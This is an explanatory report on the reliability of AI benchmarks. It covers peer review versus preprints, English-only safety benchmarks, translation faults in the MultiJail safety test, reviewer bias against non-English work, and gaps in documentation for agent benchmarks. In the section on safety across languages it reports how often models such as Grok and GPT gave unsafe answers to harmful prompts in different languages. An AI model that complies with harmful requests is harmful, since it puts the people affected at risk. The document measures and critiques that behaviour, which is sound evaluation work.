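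The example shows that researchers cited AdvBench without waiting for peer review. The citations are weaker evidence of how many people used the test, because the same paper introduced a well-known method of attacking language models, and many of the citations are probably for that method. The number of citations also doesn't show whether the requests in AdvBench are well chosen. Someone would have to inspect them, which is more likely to happen for a paper with thousands of readers than for most papers.

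### Are unreviewed benchmarks less reliable?

Reviewers ask for missing details and reject some weak papers, so benchmarks that never go through review plausibly have more problems on average. The difference may be small, though, because reviewers are least likely to see faults in reference answers and graders.

Some benchmarks that were not peer-reviewed have also had much closer inspection than a conference provides. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified through a company announcement, after three engineers had examined each of its 500 tasks. Conference reviewers could not give that many tasks the same attention, yet many of the tasks still turned out to be faulty.

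Chu and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the publication status of their 31 safety benchmarks and either citations per day (p = 0.072) or code scores from Pylint, an automatic code checker (p > 0.95).

Publication may still make a difference. The p-value of 0.072 means that if publication and citations were unrelated, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, and the charts seemed to show an association.

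With only 31 papers, the study would probably have missed any real difference that wasn't very large. For example, suppose published papers had more citations per day than preprints in about two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs. If 15 of the papers were published and 16 were not, the study would detect that difference only about a third of the time, by a rough calculation. A more uneven split would make detection even less likely.

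Chu and colleagues calculated their study's statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and found it adequate. But the calculation was for comparing benchmarks with other papers on the same topics, a much larger group, so it does not apply to comparisons within the 31.

The Pylint result has the same weakness and rests on even fewer cases, because only 27 of the benchmarks had a public repository. The high p-value means the two groups' scores looked similar, but a moderate difference could still exist among benchmarks in general. Pylint also doesn't check whether a benchmark's answers are right, so a script gets the same score whether it compares a model's answer with 145 or 155.

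A better test would compare the rate of faulty items in reviewed and unreviewed benchmarks of similar age, subject and popularity. Automated auditors like the one from Wang and colleagues now make this practical, although people would need to check a sample of the findings in each group.

### Are reviewed benchmarks reliable?

Acceptance at a leading conference does not guarantee a benchmark's quality. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced MMLU, appeared as a preprint in September 2020 and was accepted at ICLR 2021. MMLU still came last in Reuel and colleagues' quality assessment, and researchers later found errors in its questions.

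More recently, *Terminal-Bench*, by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, appeared in the proceedings of ICLR 2026. The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0.

The reviewers may not have seen those 89 tasks. An abstract of *Terminal-Bench* (2026) on the website of CISPA, a German research centre, describes version 1.5, which had 74 tasks. A conference accepts a paper as it stands at one point in time, but the files that people download may be newer. A developer who reports a score on "a peer-reviewed benchmark" could be using tasks that no reviewer has examined.

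These examples show that reviewed benchmarks can be unreliable, but not that review is useless. Both benchmarks are extremely popular, so many people have looked for faults in them. A benchmark in an obscure preprint might be much worse without anyone noticing. It is also impossible to know how many faults the two benchmarks would have had without review.

The survey by Bean and colleagues gives a broader view of peer review because it covers only papers from leading conferences. Few reported statistical tests or uncertainty, and only about half offered evidence of validity. Reviewers can see such omissions without opening a data file, but they accepted the papers anyway, so acceptance is very weak evidence that a paper includes either one.

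### Reviewing first or releasing first

The best argument for peer review is that it could catch problems, such as an ambiguous question or a flawed grader, before a benchmark is released. Authors can fix them at that stage without affecting anyone, whereas corrections after release make old and new scores harder to compare.

A conference can also make authors disclose files that a user could only ask for, because it can refuse to publish a paper without public data. NeurIPS requires all accepted papers in the track to have their data and code publicly available by the deadline for the final version. Most authors would probably release something anyway, but a firm deadline makes it harder to put off.

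Publication also leaves a citable record of the paper. At NeurIPS, this record includes the reviews and discussion, so later users can read the reviewers' objections and the authors' answers. A preprint site also keeps dated versions, and MMLU's page lists three, but readers do not normally see the criticisms that led to the changes.

The main advantage of preprints is speed. The 2026 NeurIPS track had a submission deadline of 6 May and released decisions on 24 September, 20 weeks later. The track accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, and each resubmission after a rejection can add several months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a benchmark kept private through two rounds of review might be too easy by the time it came out.

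Early release also lets far more people test the benchmark. A conference might assign four or five reviewers, while a popular preprint can attract hundreds of users with different models, computers and harnesses. Some faults, such as Terminal-Bench's tight memory limits, appear only when people run the benchmark on varied setups.

This kind of testing depends on the benchmark being popular and on somebody answering users' reports. A little-known preprint may have no reviewers and almost no users. A few conference reviews could be the only outside criticism it receives.

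Authors can release a benchmark early and still have it peer reviewed. MMLU was public for about four months before its authors posted the version that mentions ICLR. Releasing a benchmark as a clearly labelled draft during review would bring most of the benefits of both, provided that the authors give the corrected benchmark a new version number. Developers might, however, publish scores on the draft and never update them.

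ICLR's rules give authors another reason to publish formally. Its 2026 reviewer guide does not count arXiv as a peer-reviewed venue, so authors do not have to compare their work with papers that appear only there. A new benchmark could therefore pass review without any discussion of a similar one that exists only as a preprint.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks often gain their standing from peer review or citations rather than sound design. It proposes that reviewers also assess the individual test questions. In its proposed system, PeerBench, the questions stay secret until models have taken the test, then become public so that reviewers can assess each one for originality, difficulty and bias. Questions with poor reviews count for less in a model's overall score.

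Reviewers who go through every question could also check the reference answers, which conference reviewers seldom have time to do. But users cannot look for mistakes while the questions are secret, so some scores would come out before anyone outside the system had seen the faulty items. Three reviewers each spending five minutes on every question would also need a total of 50 hours to check the 200 questions in the timetable benchmark, and they would have to start again with each new set.

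## English-only benchmarks and translated tests

Most safety benchmarks test models only in English. Solanke counted 165 English-only benchmarks among the 195 in the catalogue (85%). Scores on these benchmarks can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other languages, but translating an English test can introduce new faults.

### Four problems called language bias

People use "language bias" for several problems that need different remedies. Suppose a team wants a Thai version of the timetable benchmark.

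- **Language of the items.** The original questions are all in English, so a score on them doesn't show how well a model handles the same sums in Thai.
- **Cultural content.** A perfect Thai translation might still be about trains between small English towns, which few Thai users would ever ask about.
- **Translation quality.** If the translator turns "arrives" into "departs", the reference answer no longer fits the question.
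- **Reviewers' treatment.** If the team writes new questions in Thai instead, a conference reviewer may mark the paper down for not including English.

### How the counts differ

| Review | Population | English only | Includes English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solanke | 195 safety benchmarks | 165 (85%) | Not reported |
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open safety datasets | 113 (78%) | 129 (90%) |
| *InclusionMed* | 388 medical benchmarks | Not reported | 341 (88%) |

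Röttger and colleagues found 31 datasets that were not English-only. Ten were only in Chinese, one each was only in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French, and the other 16 combined English with at least one more language. One dataset covers 106 languages, with test cases machine-translated from English. The other 143 datasets in the collection cover 31 languages between them, so this one dataset makes the collection look far more linguistically diverse than it is.

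In *InclusionMed*, 341 benchmarks are in English, which is 88% of the 388 benchmarks and 65% of the 525 language assignments.

Neither figure is the share of medical benchmarks that are English-only, but the totals put limits on it. Other languages account for 184 of the 525 assignments. If every benchmark has at least one recorded language, the 47 without English account for at least 47 of those 184, which leaves at most 137 for the benchmarks that include English. At least 204 benchmarks (53%) must then be English-only, and the number could be much closer to 341 if a few benchmarks cover many languages each. Comparing the 88% with Solanke's 85% therefore doesn't show that medical and safety benchmarks are equally dependent on English.

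*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with benchmarks in languages other than English. It excludes English-only benchmarks, but English is still the most common language, with nearly 1,000 appearances, because many benchmarks pair it with another language.

Coverage of other languages is also uneven. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 papers on safety in multiple languages, whose datasets covered 111 languages. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language with abundant digital text and strong commercial support, while only 8% included any language with almost no digital presence.

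The gap between English and other languages in LLM safety research seems to be growing. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) bases this conclusion on nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. It also found that papers on English often don't name the language they study. Anyone cataloguing such a paper has to infer that it is about English, which is probably right in most cases.

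### Does English performance carry over?

Suppose a developer reports that a model refused 95% of the harmful requests in an English test. This result directly supports a claim about English requests of that kind. To claim that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests in general, the developer has to assume that it behaves about as well in other languages and that the English requests cover the harms that matter to speakers of those languages. Claiming only that the model is safer than a rival requires weaker assumptions, because the claim would still hold if both models did worse in other languages but ranked in the same order.

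Factual knowledge transfers rather poorly between languages, at least in models from early 2025. For *MultiLoKo* (2025), Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers use popular Wikipedia pages to write 500 questions on locally relevant topics in each of 31 languages. They tested 11 models on half of the questions. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 34% correctly on average, with a gap of 35 points between its best and worst languages. GPT-4o had almost the same average but a gap of 49 points.

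These gaps partly reflect differences in the questions, since each language had its own set. Tagalog was the second-easiest language, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex. For a better comparison, the team also had people translate the non-English questions into English, so that models could be tested on the same questions in both languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 6 points higher on average when questions were in their original language. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered only 46% correctly in both.

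Bengali showed the opposite pattern. Its questions were the 26th easiest when the models answered in Bengali, but the 4th easiest after translation into English. Many of the models' errors in Bengali apparently came from poor handling of the language rather than missing knowledge.

A faulty grader can also create a language gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored under 5% on the English questions because the scoring script couldn't parse the way it phrased its answers. As a result, it appeared to be about 24 points better in other languages than in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev noticed the problem and left the model out of their comparisons between languages.

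Researchers long expected models to be least safe in "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text, such as Swahili and Javanese. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes several earlier studies that found this, including one from 2024 in which models gave unsafe answers much more often when a malicious prompt was in a lower-resource language.

The largest recent test, by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, is less one-sided. It used MultiJail, 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, to collect 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response was safe, and it agreed with human judges on at least 93% of a sample of 300.

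GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. But 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rate in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations. On average, these 16 gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safe in Bengali only because it didn't understand the request. They found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of Grok's responses. After they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language.

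The figure of 22 overstates how many separate models behave this way, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models, most of which the team ran at four randomness settings. The pattern reappeared in XSafety, a second set of prompts, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. However, those 22 included fewer Grok configurations and more GPT ones, so the result for a particular model can depend on the prompts. Several of the models were small, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

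An English score can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's safety in other languages. GPT models tended to be safer in English than in other languages, while Grok models tended to be less safe in English, so an English-only test would probably exaggerate the difference between them.

English results can still help predict behaviour in other languages. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results in nine languages and used it to predict those in the tenth. Given a random safe response and a random unsafe one, it rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time. Much of what determines a response, such as how cautious a model is and how likely a prompt is to elicit an unsafe response, seems to be shared across languages.

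### Finding faults in a translated test

The study by Zhang and colleagues appears to be the source of news stories in September 2026 about Stanford research on translated safety tests. One Taiwanese report, 林 (2026), *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, says that translation can make a model's safeguards fail, which makes the test unreliable. Translation has a smaller role in the paper itself.

Its statistical model separates several reasons why a response might be unsafe:

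P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's general resistance to harmful requests, and δ is how much that resistance changes in a given language. The term β is the difficulty of resisting the prompt in English, γ is the overall effect of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The term α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are set to zero.

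A high τ can help locate a faulty translation, because it means something unusual is happening with one prompt in one language. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A model would presumably have counted as unsafe for giving helpful advice on warming up a car.

Native speakers then rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, a total of 11%. MultiJail had used human translators, so human translation does not guarantee a sound test.

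Yet translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Poor translations are rare enough to have little effect on the overall pattern, but they can badly distort results for individual prompts. Such a test could easily mislead a developer who uses it to decide which harms need more work.

Cultural differences may explain some of the remaining cases. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts, for example, mentioned the FBI or US social security numbers, which mean little to many people elsewhere. In five cases the translation was accurate but sounded less threatening or less specific than the English, or differed from it in formality. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues treat it only as a plausible factor.

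Some faults were in the original prompts, and translation into nine languages repeated each one nine times. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

### Translated or locally written questions

Writing new questions in each language avoids translation errors and makes it easier to choose relevant topics. Wu and colleagues argue strongly for this approach. They ranked 30 models by their scores on several benchmarks and compared each ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They made separate comparisons for votes in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

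| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Chinese | Other four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Translated from English | 0.855 | 0.711 to 0.848 |
| ARC (science questions) | Google Translate | 0.818 | 0.735 to 0.803 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Written in Chinese | 0.682 | Not applicable |
| Global MMLU (exam questions) | Human translators | 0.487 | 0.331 to 0.422 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Google Translate | 0.473 | 0.303 to 0.398 |

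The main evidence for local questions is that CMMLU scores matched Chinese voters' preferences better than scores on either translation of MMLU did. This compares tests in only one language, and their questions differ, so the gap could come from the subjects they cover or how hard they are. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on 30 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.682, and from roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.473.

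The same table contains evidence that translation is not the main problem. Scores on the translated ARC and MGSM correlated better with Chinese speakers' votes than CMMLU scores did. Wu and colleagues suggest that scientific and mathematical reasoning depends less on language, so translation affects it less. If so, a test's subject matters at least as much as where its questions came from. It would help to know how well scores on the original MMLU correlate with English speakers' votes, because if that correlation is also low, translation may not explain the low figures in other languages.

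Human translation made surprisingly little difference. Global MMLU did better than the machine translation in all five languages, but never by more than 0.03.

Agreement with voters is also an imperfect standard. Between 30% and 45% of the user requests that Wu and colleagues analysed were for help with writing, and a test of exam knowledge could be sound without predicting which model's writing voters prefer.

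*MultiLoKo* provides a more controlled comparison, because the same procedure produced the questions in every language. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared scores on locally written questions with scores on human translations of the English ones. An individual model's two scores differed by up to 22 points in some languages. With 250 questions in each set, chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. The order of the languages from easiest to hardest also changed, so a developer using translated questions might work on the wrong languages.

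Switching from human to machine translation lowered the average score of all 11 models, by between 0.4 and 5.8 points, but only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking. The repairs to Terminal-Bench also affected scores more than rankings. However, the models' average scores ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, and it is much easier to preserve the order of such unequal models than of close competitors.

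Translated tests therefore seem adequate for a rough ranking of models on general knowledge, but they are much less suitable for measuring how well a model serves speakers of a particular language. Local questions measure this better, but because they differ between languages, a lower score in Khmer than in French could mean that the Khmer questions were harder. *MultiLoKo* addresses this problem by including both local and translated questions. Zhang and colleagues know of no safety benchmark that has native authors, allows comparison across languages and avoids ambiguous prompts.

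### How reviewers treat work on other languages

Researchers who write a benchmark in a language other than English may also have a harder time at peer review. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews at conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for human language. It defines language-of-study bias as judging a paper by the language it studies rather than its scientific merit.

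Language bias in peer review is negative if a reviewer devalues work because of the language it studies, or treats another language, usually English, as the required standard. It is positive if a reviewer praises the choice of language without engaging with the methods or results. Whether a request for tests in another language is biased depends on what the paper claims. Asking for tests in Japanese is biased if the paper is explicitly about Korean, but reasonable if the paper claims that its method works across languages.

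The team first sampled from a pool of 11,680 reviews at three conferences. At least three NLP researchers labelled each extract, with access to the full paper. Of the 529 extracts in the final set, 73 showed negative bias, 17 positive bias and 439 none. The team had deliberately looked for likely cases, so these counts do not estimate how common bias is.

To estimate the rates, Barkhordar and colleagues tested six language models on the labelled extracts and ran the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 15,645 reviews from six sets of conference submissions.

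| Language studied | Reviews | Reviews with bias | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 45 (0.4%) | 43 | 2 |
| One other language | 676 | 100 (14.8%) | 71 | 31 |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 80 (4.2%) | 51 | 31 |

A few reviews contained both kinds of bias, so the last two columns can add up to more than the total.

Reviews of papers on a single language other than English showed negative bias about 40 times as often as reviews of papers on English. For Chinese, the only such language with more than 50 reviews, the rate was 10.5%. Papers that introduced data or benchmarks met with negative bias more often than any other kind, in 2.2% of reviews, probably because a dataset's language is hard to overlook. The rate for papers that introduced models was 0.7%.

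In the labelled extracts, about 62% of the negative comments demanded that the work generalise to other languages, though the authors had never claimed it did. Others dismissed its impact (16%), questioned the choice of language (12%) or named English as the missing standard (9%).

Small errors could change the ratio of 40 substantially because the rate for English is so low. If Gemini wrongly flagged one in 500 reviews of English papers, more than half of the 45 cases would be mistakes. Gemini also saw only the title, abstract and review, so it could have missed a claim in the body of a paper that made a reviewer's request reasonable. Still, such errors would have to be very common in one group and rare in the other to explain the whole gap between 0.4% and 14.8%.

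It is harder to tell whether this bias reduces the number of benchmarks in other languages. Most of the reviews covered accepted papers, so the study could not measure how many papers reviewers rejected for this reason. If biased reviews lead to rejection, the true rate of bias may be higher. But most reviews of non-English work showed no bias, so the bias is unlikely to be the main reason why 85% of the safety benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue are English-only. The languages that researchers speak and the cost of writing good questions in several languages probably matter more.

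### When an English-only test is enough

Faulting an English test merely for being in English is as unfair as faulting a Korean study for leaving out Japanese. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. By this standard, a score of 85% on the timetable benchmark is good evidence about timetable questions in English. It is misleading only if someone presents it as evidence about travel planning for customers around the world.

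A test in one language can also be more reliable than a test in many, because authors who know the language well can check every item themselves. Checking the timetable benchmark takes about 17 hours in one language. Checking it in ten would take almost 170 hours and require a competent speaker of each. A small team might reasonably prefer one sound English test to ten versions with an unknown number of mistranslations.

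Each of Solanke's 165 English-only benchmarks could therefore be valid for English, though the count shows how little research exists on safety in other languages. Yong and colleagues found papers that don't state their language, which is a problem because readers may then mistake a result about English for a result about the model in general.

This defence is weakest for safety tests of systems that anyone can use. A claim about English prompts may be true, but a person who wants dangerous instructions can choose any language. The developer needs to know how the model behaves in its worst language, which an English-only test can't identify. That language was English for Grok and often Swahili or Javanese for GPT models.

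## Missing documentation and metadata

A benchmark with correct answers and working code can still be hard to use if its documentation doesn't state which version it is, how the grader works or who may copy it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) checked how fully well-known papers describe their own experiments. None of the eight papers on agent benchmarks reported what it cost to run the models or identified the exact environment they ran in.

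### Who needs which facts

Documentation is text for people, while metadata are fields that a program can read. In the documentation of the timetable benchmark, its authors might explain that they deleted ten questions for not mentioning time zones. A reader needs that explanation to decide whether to trust the benchmark. The metadata would list the version as 1.1, the number of items as 190 and the language as English. A program needs such fields to search thousands of benchmarks for one in Thai.

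Some facts, such as the licence and the number of questions, describe the benchmark and are the same for everyone who uses it. Others, such as the harness, temperature, number of attempts and date, describe a single evaluation run. If the people who ran the test leave out these details, the score can be impossible to interpret even when the benchmark is fully documented.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi started their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what was supposedly the same model. One report had used the official agent software and the other its own. The official software's version tag had also changed in the meantime, so it was unclear which version had produced the score. After an afternoon with both reports and the repository, they still did not know which score to cite.

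### What users cannot decide without each fact

| Fact about the benchmark | Timetable example | What a user cannot decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.1 | Whether two scores come from the same questions |
| Item count | 190 | How precise a score is, and whether someone ran only part of the test |
| Source of the items | Public railway timetables | Whether models may have seen the material in training |
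| Language | English | Which users the result applies to |
| Licence | Free to use and change with credit | Whether a company may use it, or a volunteer may publish a corrected copy |
| Grader | Script, version 1.1, ignores units | Whether "155 minutes" counts as correct |
| Known faults | Question 12 has a wrong answer | Whether a failure is the model's mistake or the benchmark's |

Without the item count, users cannot calculate the standard error of a score. For example, a score of 85% on 190 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

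Users can sometimes fill in undocumented details themselves, such as the number of questions or the language they are written in. Working out where the questions came from is much harder, and only the owner can supply a missing licence.

A list of known faults is probably the hardest documentation item to keep current, because it grows after release. Public issue trackers partly serve as such a list, but a user of Terminal-Bench 2.0 would have had to read dozens of reports to learn which tasks to distrust.

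### Licences

A licence sets out what other people may do with a benchmark's files. Reuel and colleagues give full marks for licensing only if the paper or repository clearly states the conditions for using, changing and distributing the benchmark. They point out that companies might not be able to use a benchmark that has no licence.

Licences matter for maintenance too. Without one, another researcher may need the copyright holder's permission to correct the answer of 145 in the timetable benchmark and publish the repaired version. If the benchmark is abandoned, the error could remain uncorrected even if a volunteer is willing to fix it.

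One licence may not cover a whole benchmark, because the code, the questions and the material behind the questions can have different owners. The timetable benchmark's licence, for example, can't grant rights that belong to the railway. For full marks on data sources, Reuel and colleagues also expect developers to list the licences of all the data they used and explain how they complied with them.

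It is less clear how many benchmarks lack a licence. Solanke recorded licences for the catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks but does not report how many have none. At least five owners added a licence after Röttger and colleagues contacted them, so some missing licences are probably oversights that take a few minutes to correct.

### Almost no standardised metadata

Almost none of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed in 2024 met their criterion for standardised metadata. A benchmark earns all 15 points only if its metadata are complete and follow a recognised standard. A few basic fields earn 5 points.

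The paper does not give the average score for this criterion. It refers readers to an appendix for the averages, but the charts there cover only whole stages, such as documentation. Scores for individual criteria are on the BetterBench website, where users have to open each benchmark's entry separately.

Poor metadata barely affected the documentation scores because standardised metadata is only one of 19 documentation criteria. A benchmark that scores 0 on it loses at most about 0.8 points out of 15.

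The low result does not necessarily mean that developers ignored an established practice. Croissant, Reuel and colleagues' example of a metadata standard, dates from 2024, while MMLU had been public since 2020. Developers of older benchmarks could have added a Croissant file, but they had little time to do so before the assessment.

The checklist that Reuel and colleagues wrote for developers also omits this criterion. It contains 40 of the 46 criteria, and the six missing ones all concern data documentation, including standardised metadata and a permanent identifier. A developer could therefore complete the checklist without learning that the assessment covers metadata.

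### An audit of twelve papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones. One auditor read each paper and its public repository and scored five fields. A field gets 1 if the information is disclosed, 0.5 if partly disclosed and 0 if absent. The overall score is the average of the fields that apply.

- **Identity:** the benchmark's version, the tasks used and the version of the grader.
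- **Harness:** the scaffold, instructions, tools, stopping rule and environment.
- **Inference:** the model, the software that ran it, the sampling settings, the date and the number of attempts.
- **Cost:** the amount of text processed, the number of tool calls, the time taken and the price.
- **Failures:** how many tasks failed for each reason, such as a refusal or a time-out.

Only the identity field describes the benchmark itself. The other four describe the paper's experiments, so a low score does not mean the test questions are poorly documented.

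| Benchmark | Overall | Identity | Harness | Inference | Cost | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 0.70 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| WebArena | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mind2Web | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| VisualWebArena | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MLE-bench | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OSWorld | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GAIA | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
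| SWE-bench | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean of the eight agent benchmarks** | **0.38** | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.88 | 1 | n/a | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| HumanEval | 0.75 | 1 | n/a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 1 | n/a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MMLU | 0.50 | 1 | n/a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Mean of the four static benchmarks** | **0.66** | 1.00 | n/a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Under the scoring rules, a paper that mentions "the test set" without its size gets only half credit for identity. A description of typical mistakes does not qualify as a failure breakdown unless it includes counts. AgentBench earned full marks for its failure breakdown with a table of how often each type of failure occurred in each of its eight environments.

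The auditor found missing details but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that software should record such details automatically, because stricter peer review can't recover them if nobody wrote them down.

The gap between the two groups comes from cost, identity and failures. The paper attributes part of it to the harness field, which applies only to agents, but without that field the agent mean would be 0.36, slightly lower than with it. The agent papers did slightly better than the older ones on inference settings.

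### How SWE-bench scored 0.20

SWE-bench had the joint lowest score, which surprised Moghadasi and Ghaderi because so much research on agents relies on it.

The SWE-bench paper gives the number of tasks (2,294), where to find them and the rule for passing one. It does not give a version for the tasks or the grader, so the benchmark received 0.5 for identity.

The SWE-bench paper received 0 for the harness. The team tested models directly, with a prompt template instead of an agent, and the paper lists no tools or environment image.

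The paper earned another 0.5 for its description of inference. It states that the models used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next piece of text, and produced one solution per task. It omits the date and the software that ran the team's own model, SWE-Llama.

The paper reports that training SWE-Llama took 20 hours on four A100 chips, but not the cost of running any of the models on the tasks, so it scored 0 for cost. It also scored 0 for failures, because it describes common weaknesses, such as overly simple edits, without counting them.

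The five scores add up to 1, so their average is 0.20. The audit covered only the original SWE-bench paper, and later papers that test agents on the benchmark would presumably score higher on the harness field.

### Why a tag can change and a digest cannot

None of the eight agent papers fully identified its environment. Full marks required a digest of the environment's image, or something equivalent, in the paper or repository.

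An image is a saved copy of an environment, including the software a task needs. A tag is a name the image's owner chooses, such as "timetable-env:latest". The owner can later build a new image with a newer calendar library and give it the same tag. Two developers who run the same command six months apart may then get different software without warning.

A digest is a long string of characters that a program computes from the image's contents. If even one file changes, the digest changes, so the owner can't reuse the old digest for a new image. A developer who requests an image by its digest gets exactly that image or an error message. The commit identifiers in the Inspect Evals register identify exact versions of code in the same way.

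The set-up instructions for OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, rely on a tag. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, provides a recipe for building its environment but no digest of a finished image, so two people who follow the recipe on different days could get different package versions.

Even with a digest, the owner can delete the image, and the digest does not cover a live website that the agent visits during a task.

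### How reliable the audit is

One person scored all the papers in a single pass, and several of the scores are debatable. SWE-bench's 0 for the harness could have been "not applicable", because the team did not use an agent. Its 0.5 for inference also seems low compared with AgentBench's 1, since both papers omit the software that ran their open models. Marking the harness "not applicable" and raising the inference score to 1 would increase SWE-bench's overall score from 0.20 to 0.38.

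The scores for reporting compute use are also inconsistent. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, received full marks for reporting the computing used in training, but SWE-bench received 0 for reporting the same kind of information. AgentBench reports roughly how many model calls its tests required. The auditor considered giving it half credit but gave it 0.

If SWE-bench scored 0.38, AgentBench got 0.5 for cost and MBPP got 0, the agent mean would rise to 0.41 and the static mean would fall to 0.59. The gap between them would shrink by about a third.

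The auditor scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from the papers' abstracts and the benchmarks' repositories because the web versions of the papers failed to load. Details in the full papers could have raised the scores.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that twelve famous papers are also too few to represent the field. They recommend auditing 50 to 100 papers, with at least two people scoring each one. The finding about digests is more reliable than the averages because it depends less on judgement.

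### Formats for recording the missing facts

Researchers have proposed several standard forms that cover different parts of the problem. One of the newest, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), introduces a shared format and a public collection for evaluation results.

| Format | What it describes | Main reader | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | People | Why and how the authors collected and prepared the data, and its intended uses |
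| Croissant | A dataset | Programs | The files, their structure, the version and the licence |
| Benchmark card | A benchmark | People | The purpose, tasks, metric and limitations |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest | One agent run | Programs | The five fields in their audit |
| *Every Eval Ever* record | One run and its results | Programs | Who ran the test, the model, the settings, the scores and, optionally, every answer |

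No single documentation format is enough. For the timetable benchmark, a datasheet would explain why the authors chose certain railways, and a Croissant file would identify the answer column in machine-readable form. Neither would necessarily show whether the grader accepts "155 minutes". A benchmark card could include that, but comparing two published scores would also require a record of each run.

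Solanke recommends that every new benchmark also come with an entry in a standard metric format, because the same metric name can have different meanings.

*Every Eval Ever* accepts incomplete records, so it can include older results whose settings nobody wrote down. Nobody can change an accepted record without an explicit correction. The collection keeps two published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B model, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different evaluation harnesses, so readers can see the discrepancy.

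### How widely people use them

By 4 May 2026, *Every Eval Ever* contained more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Volunteers can convert results from papers and leaderboards without the original evaluators' help, so these totals are weak evidence of how many model developers have adopted the format.

The collection also shows which details evaluators usually leave out. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in for each of 31 reporting formats, then averaged the rates, giving every format equal weight.

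| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Limit on the length of answers | 23% |

Result records usually include the names of the model and benchmark but often omit the run settings. The platform matters because the same model can give different answers through different providers. When each result is weighted equally, rather than each format, the platform is unknown or missing for 98% of results, so the formats with the most results must lack this information especially often.

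Another figure in the same table, 3% for licences, refers to the models' licences and says nothing about how many benchmarks have one.

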